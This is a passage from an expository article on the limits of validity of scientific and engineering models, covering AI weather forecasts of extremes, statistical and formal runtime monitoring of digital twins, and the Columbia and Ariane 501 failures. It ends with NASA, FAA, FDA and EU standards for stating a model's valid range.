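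Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The three AI models forecast a single value, which their training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 and 42 °C are equally likely, the ideal forecast of this kind is 40 °C. On the days that reach 42 °C, that forecast will be 2 degrees too low, even though it was ideal given what was known. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by also selecting cases in which the forecast itself broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But they were still comparing an average with a single possible course of the weather.

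Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared physics-based and AI ensembles, which give a range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for extremes.

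Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017. The archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained on data through 2021, so some of these records may not have been new to it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used records up to 2021 instead. The four AI ensembles they tested still beat the physics-based one for heat and cold in nearly all comparisons. For heat, the advantage grew with the margin by which the record was broken. For wind, it shrank as margins and lead times increased. In a separate comparison of single-value forecasts, switching the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models.

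These results are compatible with the failure on Category 5 storms. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, so a network's training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere. FourCastNet's training data had no comparable tropical storms from anywhere. The October papers are good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast local records, but they don't test conditions that are new everywhere on the planet.

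### Successful and failed extrapolation in other fields

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) tests StormGen, a model that generates possible rainstorms over southeast Texas for planning flood defences. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 versions of each from its first hours of rain. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity, and this share didn't fall systematically for more severe storms. Because the researchers had set the model to produce extreme storms, the test shows that it can generate realistic ones but not that it can predict which storms will become extreme.

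In materials science, learned *interatomic potentials* replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested these potentials at pressures from 0 to 150 gigapascals and found that accuracy fell considerably as pressure rose. Further training on high-pressure examples improved accuracy, so they attribute the decline to the original training data rather than the design of the networks.

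*Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also supports this. It tested predictions of the energy needed to split a crystal, scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Models trained on a broad set of materials scored above 0.88, while one trained on catalysts scored −2.56, so its squared error was about three and a half times that of guessing the average. A model's design can still affect how well it extrapolates. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential with explicit high-order many-body correlations*, built knowledge of chemical bonds into the formula and got better extrapolation to high pressures and temperatures, with similar accuracy inside the training range.

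The evidence on fluid flow is thinner. *Neural-POD* (2026) trained a network on viscosities from 0.005 to 0.01 and found that the flow patterns it produced were still consistent with the reference at 0.004. This test went only modestly beyond the training range and compared basic patterns instead of complete flows. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically compared the main types of network on a standard flow problem at Reynolds numbers outside their training data.

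### What held-out tests can show

A held-out test measures the error where test data exist. If the developer chooses the test cases at random, they resemble the training data, and the result applies to new cases of the same kind. Such a test correctly measured FourCastNet's accuracy on global weather but gave almost no information about its accuracy on Category 5 storms.

Withholding a whole group, such as the strongest storms, is a better test of extrapolation. It still doesn't test the final model, because developers normally train that on all the data. The final model's limit lies beyond the strongest storm on record, where there are no observations to check it against. The test therefore provides evidence about the training method, and applying the result to the final model assumes that it will extrapolate beyond the full data as well as the test model did beyond the reduced data.

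Developers can test a surrogate on conditions outside the observed record by treating a detailed simulation as the truth. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) recommends this for networks that add local detail to climate projections, and reports that networks trained only on past climate can underestimate future change. Including warmer simulated climates in the training data helps. Such a test measures only how well the surrogate matches the simulation, so developers need separate evidence that the simulation of the warmer climate is accurate.

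The number of independent test cases also limits what a test can show. Even if a model passed on all 20 Category 5 storms, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 passes without a failure. Thousands of grid cells in the same heatwave don't count as thousands of independent cases.

The same applies to a boundary score. A low density score or a small disagreement is evidence of accuracy only if someone has shown that it goes with errors within the user's tolerance, in cases like the user's. The developer should choose the cutoff on one set of withheld groups and measure the errors on another. The developer could then report in the declared domain, for example, that 3 of 400 test cases with a density score below 0.8 had errors above the tolerance, and that all 400 came from materials families absent from the training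 data. A user whose material belongs to a family in neither the training data nor the test would still have to judge whether it is similar enough to the materials tested.

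## Checking during operation that a digital twin still holds

The tests described so far end before anyone relies on the model, and a declared domain describes the system as it was during those tests. This is a problem for digital twins, because operators may use the twin of a pump or a robot arm for years while the machine wears, its sensors drift and its surroundings change.

A machine in use also constantly supplies new evidence, which software can use for two checks. A *domain check* compares the measured conditions with the declared domain. An *agreement check* compares the twin's predictions with measurements.

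Suppose the twin of a water pump predicts flow from motor speed. It also estimates how fast an internal seal is wearing, which no sensor measures. The twin's declared domain covers water from 5 to 60 °C.

| Event | Domain check | Agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| The impeller wears and the flow falls by 8% | Pass | Fail |
| The water warms to 75 °C, which wears the seal faster but hardly affects the flow | Fail | Pass |
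| The flow sensor drifts and reads 8% low | Pass | Fail |
| The temperature sensor sticks at 40 °C while the water warms to 75 °C | Pass | Pass |

The domain check misses the worn impeller because the speed and temperature are still in range. The agreement check misses the hot water because the only prediction it can test is still right. When the flow sensor drifts, the agreement check fails even though the pump and the twin are both fine, so a mismatch doesn't show which part is faulty. Neither check detects the stuck temperature sensor.

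### Residuals and cumulative sums

The simplest way to check that a digital twin still matches its machine is to track the *residual*, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. Engineers record residuals while the machine is working normally, calculate their standard deviation σ, and set an alarm for any later residual that is more than a few σ from zero.

A threshold of 3σ sounds strict. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a healthy machine exceeds it only 0.27% of the time. But a sensor that reports ten times a second gives 864,000 readings a day. If the readings are independent, the expected number of false alarms is

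0.0027 × 864,000 ≈ 2,300 a day

A machine that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be useful. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table shows the average detection delay after a fault shifts all residuals by 1σ.

| Test | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading beyond 3σ | 2,300 a day | 4 seconds |
| Single reading beyond 4σ | 55 a day | 74 seconds |
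| Single reading beyond 5σ | One every two days | 53 minutes |
| Cumulative sum | One every two days | 3 seconds |

The *cumulative-sum* test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does much better because it adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading alone. Let z be the residual divided by σ. After each reading, the software calculates

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

and raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. A second sum does the same for negative residuals. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while the machine is healthy. With k = 0.5, residuals of 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9 take S from 0 to 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0. The last row of the table uses k = 0.5 and h = 13.2. For a large, sudden jump, the single-reading test is slightly faster.

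The test can also be too sensitive. Suppose the twin's predictions have always been off by 0.3σ, which may be well within the user's tolerance. If the engineers didn't subtract this offset first, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm about every six minutes.

The false-alarm figures also depend on the readings being independent, which is unlikely at ten readings a second. If each random error lasts a full second, so that ten readings in a row share it, the same cumulative-sum test gives at least four false alarms a minute. Engineers therefore need to set the limit using long recordings from the healthy machine, not just the formula for independent readings.

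### Carrying a safety proof over to a running machine

Residual tests detect a mismatch but don't show whether it matters for safety. ModelPlex, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, connects the check to a safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) summarizes the method and points out that a proof about a model applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate.

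The method starts with a model α of one control cycle, in which the controller makes a decision and the physics then runs until the next decision. Engineers first prove

φ → [α*]ψ

Here φ describes the permitted starting states, ψ is the safety condition, and α* means any number of cycles. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that every run from a permitted start ends in a safe state.

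While the machine operates, software compares each measured state with the one before. The condition given by Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, is

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺)

where x stands for the model's variables, which start at the previous measurements, and x⁺ for the new measurements. The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run". In words, the model must have some run that leads from the previous measurements to the new ones.

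If the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes, its present state is safe. Each passing pair is a possible step of the model, so the steps together form a possible run, and the proof covers all runs. A theorem prover works out in advance which inequalities guarantee the condition, so the machine only has to do a little arithmetic in each cycle.

Mitsch and Platzer explain why software shouldn't simply monitor the safety condition. In their example, a controller fills a tank that must not overflow. An alarm triggered by the water passing the top would go off only after water had spilled.

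A model that assumes exact sensors and valves makes the monitor too strict, because real ones always have some error. Including the expected errors in the model and proving safety again fixes this. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, the sensor reads 90, and the controller acts every 20 seconds. With exact measurements, the safe inflow is at most 10/20 = 0.5 litres per second. If the reading can be 2 litres off, the flow 10% higher than commanded and the clock 5% slow, the limit falls to about 0.35 litres per second. Errors within these bounds then no longer trigger the monitor, but the tank fills more slowly.

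### A robot that has to stop in time

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, tested the approach on a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. The robot measures its distance d from the obstacle, and its controller chooses a speed v of up to V. At most ε seconds pass between decisions. The robot may drive only if

d ≥ εV

and otherwise has to stop. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a cycle of 0.22 seconds, it needs at least 5.5 centimetres. The model treats stopping as instantaneous, so the researchers subtract the real stopping distance of about 2.5 centimetres from the measured distance.

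One monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. The new speed must be zero, or the distance must satisfy the rule above and the speed must be between 0 and V. A second monitor checks the physics after time t⁺:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The new distance d⁺ has to be large enough for the robot to continue at its present speed until the end of the cycle. A check against the model's exact prediction, d⁺ = d − vt⁺, would fail constantly because the distance sensor can be 3 centimetres off. The looser condition is enough for the safety proof.

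However, the second monitor can also miss a clear departure from the model, which assumes that the obstacle stands still. Suppose the robot is 20 centimetres from the obstacle and driving at top speed while the obstacle approaches at 45 centimetres per second. After 0.2 seconds, the model predicts a distance of 15 centimetres, but the real distance is 6. The monitor requires only 0.5 centimetres, so the check passes. The robot may keep driving because the distance is more than 5.5 centimetres, and it collides with the obstacle before the next reading. The check correctly showed that the robot was safe at that moment, but the proof that it would stay safe assumed a stationary obstacle.

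A third kind of monitor, Mitsch and Platzer's *prediction monitor*, checks whether the system could become unsafe before the next cycle if the physics departs from the model by up to a stated amount. For an obstacle that may approach at up to 45 centimetres per second, the robot would need a distance of 0.22 × (25 + 45) = 15.4 centimetres to keep driving, so it would have stopped at 6 centimetres. The monitor needs a limit on how wrong the model can be, because no safety guarantee is possible without one. Even with that limit, a stationary robot can't avoid an obstacle that keeps approaching.

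In the experiments, the robot started 75 centimetres from the obstacle. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the first monitor overrode it about 4.6 centimetres away, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. The monitors also detected obstacles that moved towards the robot, but in those cases the software could only try to stop the robot, with no guarantee of success. The paper is inconsistent about whether this worked in simulation. Its text reports that the robot stayed safe, but a caption mentions a collision caused by the environment.

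These results reflect a general difference between bad commands and physical behavior that departs from the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback controller can always recover from a bad command, because the software can discard the command before it takes effect. When the physical behavior departs from the model, the proof requires the fallback to act from the moment the departure begins, but a real monitor detects the departure only at the next measurement.

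### Testing against reachable sets

Another way to connect measurements to a proof is to calculate the model's *reachable sets*. The reachable set at a point in time contains every output the model can produce, given limits on its disturbances, sensor noise and starting state. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a safety proof in which engineers calculate these sets, or slightly larger ones, and check that none overlaps an unsafe region.

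The proof carries over to the machine if the machine's outputs always stay inside the model's reachable sets, a relation called *reachset conformance*. A test of it has four steps:

1. Record the machine's starting state, its inputs, and its outputs with their times.
2. Calculate the model's reachable set at each of those times, for the same start and inputs.
3. Check that every measured output lies inside the set for its time.
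4. If one lies outside, widen the model's limits on disturbances and noise, or replace the model.

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses tests like this for robots that touch other objects, and searches for the smallest reachable sets that still contain the measurements. Small sets matter because a model with very wide limits conforms to almost anything, but its reachable sets may overlap the unsafe region, in which case the safety proof fails.

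Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare this relation with two stricter ones. Suppose a disturbance may move a resting pendulum 1 degree left or 1 degree right, and the model predicts that the second reading will match the first. Both positions are reachable at both times, so a reading of 1 degree left followed by 1 degree right passes the reachset test, even though no single run of the model produces that sequence. *Trace conformance* requires one run that reproduces the whole sequence, and *simulation conformance* requires that run to also match internal states such as the pendulum's speed.

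The choice of conformance relation matters in practice. In the pendulum experiment, the reachable sets of models fitted for reachset conformance contained 99% of new recordings, but no single run of those models could reproduce any of the recordings. An engineer who wants to prove that events happen in a certain order, such as a valve always closing before a pump starts, needs at least trace conformance.

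A finite number of recordings can't prove conformance for all future behaviour, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges. Lützow and colleagues instead limit the probability of a violation. If the method adjusts d limits to fit n recordings, the model will on average cover at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

of new recordings. For an industrial robot arm with d = 7 and n = 200, that is 96.5%, and the model's reachable sets in fact contained about 98%. Each recording consisted of five readings a tenth of a second apart, after the researchers had filtered out fast fluctuations, so the result doesn't cover longer movements or the unfiltered signals. For the pendulum, 500 recordings are enough to guarantee 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160.

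These guarantees assume that new recordings come from the same conditions as the old ones. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantees don't hold under changed operating conditions, which include the wear and drift that a digital twin has to handle. The reachable sets can still be used as an alarm, but 95% coverage allows a healthy machine to fail one run in 20, or up to 50 false alarms a day at 1,000 runs a day. Counting failures over several runs works better. If the runs are independent and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs is only about 0.3%, so five failures are good evidence that something has changed.

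### Switching between models in real time

When a check fails, a machine with several models can switch to another one. Biglari and Denil tried this in the simulated lane changes described earlier, using validity frames to choose the model. Their simplest model assumes that each nearby car keeps its current speed. A second adds acceleration. A third also simulates the other drivers' lane changes, but needs much more computation. Only the third is valid when a nearby car's indicator is flashing.

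The researchers first arranged the models in a graph that linked every model to every other, but searching it was too slow for real-time use. They replaced it with a decision tree, in which the car first checks for a flashing indicator and then chooses among the models valid in that situation. They had to build the tree by hand and found no general method for deciding which condition to check first or for converting the graph automatically.

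Biglari and Denil argue that simpler models need less computation, but they report no measurements showing that switching between models saves any. Their published algorithm runs both the simpler and the more detailed model, and uses the simpler one if both lead to the same decision. If the car did this while driving, it would do more computation than if it always used the detailed model. Switching can save computation only if engineers compare the models in advance and store the conditions in which they agree, as the researchers proposed in earlier work.

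The study also assumed that all the models had already been validated. The switch depends on a condition that the car can sense, so if another driver changes lanes without signalling, the simpler models are outside their domain but the domain check still passes. An agreement check would detect the error only after the other car had started to move across.

### What agreement in operation leaves untested

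Agreement between the twin and the machine can't prove the twin valid, though a clear mismatch can refute it. Agreement in operation also covers only what the machine has actually done. While the small robot drives at a steady speed, every reading can match the model without testing the brakes. If the floor is wet and the robot needs 10 centimetres to stop instead of 2.5, operators will first see the mismatch when it tries to stop at top speed, too late to avoid the obstacle. They can reduce this risk by testing the brakes at a safe distance before each trip.

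Updating the twin can also hide a fault. Suppose the pump's twin recalculates the pump's efficiency every hour to match the measured flow. As the impeller wears, the estimated efficiency falls from 80% to 65%, and the flow residuals stay close to zero. But perhaps nobody has tested the twin's other predictions on a pump this worn. The declared domain should therefore include limits on the parameters the twin adjusts, so the domain check can detect wear that the agreement check misses.

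The acceptable delay in detection depends on how quickly harm can follow. The cumulative-sum test described earlier took about 3 seconds to detect a small shift. That is fast enough for a pump that wears over months, but a car on a motorway travels about 80 metres in that time. The experiments described here don't show how well such checks work in everyday service. Bohrer and colleagues used a small laboratory robot, Lützow and colleagues simulations and existing recordings, and Biglari and Denil a simulation. None of them measured how often the checks miss a fault in a working machine, or how long they take to detect one.

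## Accidents outside a model's range, and the standards for stating one

A stated domain of validity protects people only if someone checks the planned use against it and acts on the result. The official reports on the accidents below describe how this can go wrong. In each case it matters whether anyone knew the limit and wrote it down, whether the model's users saw it, and whether anyone acted on it.

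### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that the foam made a hole in the wing's leading edge, which let hot air into the wing.

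While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage. Carbon panels protected the leading edge of the wing, and tiles covered the underside. For the tiles, the engineers used a formula called Crater:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d, ρ and V are the length, diameter, density and speed of the debris. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adjusted it to fit tests on shuttle tiles. They normally used it before a launch to decide whether small pieces of ice were a threat.

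The tests used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 millilitres) and single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle. The Board compared Crater's limits with the foam.

| Quantity | Crater's limits | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
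| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was within three of these five limits. Its diameter was 3 times the limit and its volume 400 times the limit, so the size of the violation depends on which quantity the engineer looks at. During the flight, the engineers estimated the volume at up to 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the largest volume tested.

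Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers regarded Crater as conservative because it had overestimated the depth of damage in tests. They discounted its prediction for this reason, and because the formula left out the tile's lower layer, which is denser and much stronger than the rest.

The first reason relies on extrapolating the model's error as well as the model. Crater overpredicted the damage from small projectiles, but that is weak evidence that it would also overpredict for a piece hundreds of times larger. An error can change direction with size, as it did when the reactor code TRAC predicted coolant bypass. The second reason makes physical sense, but no test had shown that the dense layer would stop such a large piece. A more cautious conclusion would have been that the team could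 not use Crater to confirm or rule out serious damage and needed other evidence, such as photographs of the wing.

The hole was in a carbon panel, which Crater didn't cover. The engineers had a similar formula for these panels, based on 1984 tests with cylinders of ice less than an inch wide. It predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. On one possible path, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it wouldn't penetrate even at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

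### How the warning got lost

Crater's limits were known. The engineer who ran it had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about using it on such a large piece. He didn't consult the more experienced engineers at another Boeing office, who had done or supervised this work until then.

On 24 January the team briefed the managers who handled engineering problems during the flight. The engineers stressed that the foam was far larger than anything in their database. But one of their slides was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 was on its last line. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested to the Board that a better title would have ended "Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

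The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, a manager summarized it for the team in charge of the mission in about three minutes, without the slides. He called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool". He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, the angle and where it hit, but not that Crater was being used outside its tested range. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam.

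Managers had also recorded their low level of concern before any analysis started. Engineers requested photographs of the wing in orbit three times, but NASA never obtained any. The Board criticized NASA for making the engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a standard under which an inconclusive model result counts in favor of safety. It said managers should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe.

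### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software reused from Ariane 4. The software's assumption about the rocket's flight path had a limited domain of validity, even though the software wasn't a simulation.

The software was part of the system that measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed well below this limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the system's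 computer shut down. The backup computer ran identical software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist.

The designers had known that numbers like this one could cause trouble. They found seven at risk and protected four, leaving three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these three either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The source code didn't include these reasons, and the Board found that the large amount of documentation obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

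The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for this system. The supplier tested the equipment for environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5's, but nobody tested it with the velocities of an Ariane 5 launch. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the system with a simplified software version. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

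The Inquiry Board argued that every mission-critical device should have a "declaration of limitation" listing the restrictions its design imposes. It also recommended including the flight path in specifications and test requirements. The two recommendations depend on each other. A declaration that the number must stay below 32,767 is useful only if someone calculates how large it will get on the new rocket.

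The alignment function also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The project had kept it so both rockets would have the same software, presumably because it seemed unwise to change something that worked. Turning it off would have prevented this failure even if no one had stated the function's range.

### Stalls in airliner simulators

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, exceeds a critical value. Below that value, lift rises fairly steadily with the angle. Above it, the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops, and the aircraft may roll suddenly. Manufacturers collect less flight-test data above the critical angle than in normal flight because deliberately stalling an airliner is risky. A simulator still has to calculate forces at every angle, so its makers may extrapolate from data at smaller angles.

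In December 1996, a DC-8 cargo plane crashed in Virginia during a test flight, killing all six people aboard. The crew had deliberately slowed it towards a stall and failed to recover. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's control inputs and his captain's failure to correct them. The contributing causes it listed were a stall warning that didn't work and a training simulator that reproduced the aircraft's stall poorly.

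The 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, in which 50 people died, is a less direct example. The captain pulled back on the controls when the stall warning went off, which made the stall worse. Airline pilots at the time mostly practised recovering at the first warning, without letting the simulator stall fully. This kept training within the range where simulators were reasonably accurate, but gave pilots little practice in recovering from a full stall. The crash therefore doesn't show that a simulator taught the captain the wrong response. The safety board recommended training for full stalls, with simulators accurate enough for it and a warning when a simulator leaves its valid range.

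### How much a written range would have helped

The cases differ in where the process broke down.

| | Columbia | Ariane 501 | Airliner simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone know the limit? | Yes | The designers knew of the risk but misjudged the margin | Specialists knew that data on full stalls were scarce |
| Was it in writing? | Yes | Not in the specification or the code | Not in a form that instructors could use during a session |
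| Did the users see it? | The engineers did, but the final summary left it out | No | Often not |
| Did anyone act on it? | The engineers asked for photographs, but managers didn't obtain them | No | Airlines mostly avoided full stalls in training |

A written range would probably have helped most with Ariane, if someone had compared it with the new flight path. Columbia's engineers already had a written range, but they needed a clear statement of what going outside it meant for the result, and managers who would treat an unreliable answer as a reason to look for better evidence. Stating the range of a simulator could stop an instructor from teaching the wrong response, but pilots could practise full stalls only after someone had collected better data and improved the models.

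Accident reports are good evidence about how organisations lose or ignore warnings, because investigators can read the emails, interview the people involved and repeat the calculations. But they can't show how often this happens. Three accident reports would look much the same whether engineers had used models outside their range ten times or 10,000 times. The reports also leave out launches that went well because an engineer checked a limit. And investigators know the outcome, which makes it easier to pick out the one line on a slide that mattered.

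### NASA's standard

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations partly in response to the Columbia report. It issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full one in 2008. The current version, from March 2024, has 43 requirements.

NASA distinguishes three ranges for a model. The *domain of validation* covers the inputs for which the model's results agree well enough with measurements or another accepted reference. The *domain of verification* covers the inputs for which the program solves its equations accurately enough. The *limits* of the model are the widest bounds within which it works at all.

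The developers also have to record the model's permissible uses. According to NASA's list of points to consider, this record should cover:

- the type of model, its field and its purpose
- what the model includes, leaves out and assumes
- the limits on its parameters that come from its design, verification and validation
- the accuracy, precision and uncertainty of its outputs

This is close to a validity frame, and NASA notes that each output can have its own domain. But a region that *encloses* the successful tests can also include large untested gaps, like the one between the separate ranges for pipe flow.

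NASA requires an analyst who goes beyond a model's permissible uses or its domains of verification and validation to attach a warning to the results, stating the type of limit exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the results. For Crater, the warning might have read: "Debris volume is 640 times the largest tested. The error at this size is unknown and could be in either direction." The engineers' slide contained the first sentence but not the second. Criticality analysts would subtract an extension margin in such a case, whereas NASA allows the result to be reported unchanged with the warning.

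NASA also has a scale that rates credibility from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, five about the model's development and six about a particular use of it. Two of these factors relate most directly to the domain of validity.

| Level | Validation | Suitability for the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All results agree with the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation | Inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
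| 3 | All important results agree with the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range | Inside the domain of verification, with minor differences from earlier uses |
| 2 | Some important results agree with a representative system | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound and suits the problem | The purpose and assumptions fit, but the use is new or very different |
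| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

(For levels 2 to 4 of validation, a more detailed model can take the place of the measurements if it meets the conditions for that level itself.)

Crater's use on Columbia could have scored at most 1 for suitability, because the foam's diameter was outside the formula's limits. But the scale can be misleading, because level 3 doesn't require the use to be inside the domain of validation. A program that accurately solves the wrong equations could score 3 out of 4 if people had used it in a similar way before. The analyst would still have to attach the warning, and a manager should give that warning more weight than the score.

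NASA advises against combining the factors, since a high score for documentation can't make up for a lack of tests. Each project sets its own minimum scores and must report any shortfall to the people making the decision. The report must also include an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that none is available. The standard is binding only where a NASA directive or contract cites it, although NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

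### A map of the simulator's data

In 2014 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed new standards for simulators used to practise full stalls and recovery from other extreme positions (*Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope*). The final rule, published in 2016, covers how far the aerodynamic model must extend beyond the stall, which data are acceptable, and how expert pilots should evaluate the result.

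Under the resulting rules, known as Part 60, the operator of a simulator for full-stall training must declare the range of angles of attack and sideslip (the sideways angle of the airflow) for which the model is valid for training. The range must extend at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. The operator must also identify the sources of the data.

For training in recovery from extreme positions, the rules divide the simulator's range into three regions:

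- In the *flight-test* region, engineers have matched the model to measurements from the real aircraft, and confidence is high.
- In the *wind-tunnel or analytical* region, the model rests on wind-tunnel tests or other reliable predictions, and confidence is moderate.
- In the *extrapolated* region, the model continues a trend or simply holds the last value, and confidence is low.

The instructor must be able to see how far the simulator can be trusted during a manoeuvre, for example on a chart of the aircraft's path through these regions. If a trainee recovers successfully but spent part of the manoeuvre in the extrapolated region, the instructor knows not to treat the simulator's response there as realistic. This display addresses the problem that Columbia's managers had by showing the limit to the person making the decision when they make it.

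Real stalls vary from one attempt to the next, so the rules don't require a simulator to copy every stall exactly. It can be acceptable if its behaviour is typical of the aircraft type and pilots who know such stalls find it convincing. This standard is reasonable if the property of interest is whether trainees learn the right recovery, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how much height a particular aircraft will lose.

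### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices use simulations to show, for example, that an implant won't break. The main standard for judging these models is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. According to NASA, V&V 40 adapts several concepts from NASA's own standard. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how to apply the V&V 40 approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

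Under V&V 40, the manufacturer first states the question it needs to answer and the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role in answering that question. It then assesses the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be. The manufacturer must also explain how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use.

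Suppose a company simulates the metal frame of an artificial heart valve. If the company uses the simulation only to choose which of five sizes to test in the laboratory, an error might lead it to test the wrong size, but it will still have laboratory results. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, the same error could put a weak valve into a patient. The second use needs much stronger evidence even though the equations, loads and materials are identical, so stating only the range of loads and materials would leave out the difference in use.

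However, neither document gives a universal tolerance. The manufacturer sets goals for the evidence and justifies them to the regulator, so two companies with similar models could propose different goals. The guidance also covers only models based on physics or other known mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* explains.

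### Automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles can't test every dangerous situation on a road or track, so regulators accept some evidence from simulation. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. As adopted in 2022, its framework is very similar to the one in United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the purpose.

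The manufacturer has to describe the simulation's scope, assumptions, known limitations and sources of uncertainty, and compare its results with physical tests. The comparison should cover as much as possible of the conditions the simulation will be used for.

These conditions relate to the vehicle's *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automated system is designed to drive. This is easy to confuse with the simulation's domain of validity. A vehicle may be designed to drive in heavy rain even though nobody has checked the simulated radar in heavy rain. A thousand successful simulated trips in the rain would then provide little evidence about the real vehicle.

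### Evidence that the standards work

There is little direct evidence that these standards have led to better decisions. Before writing its handbook, NASA tried out its standard on four projects, including models of the Orion capsule landing in water and of a Mars lander's powered descent. The lessons were about how to apply the standard, and favored a structured process, consistent terms and more attention to the limits of models. They don't show whether any prediction became more accurate or any manager made a different choice.

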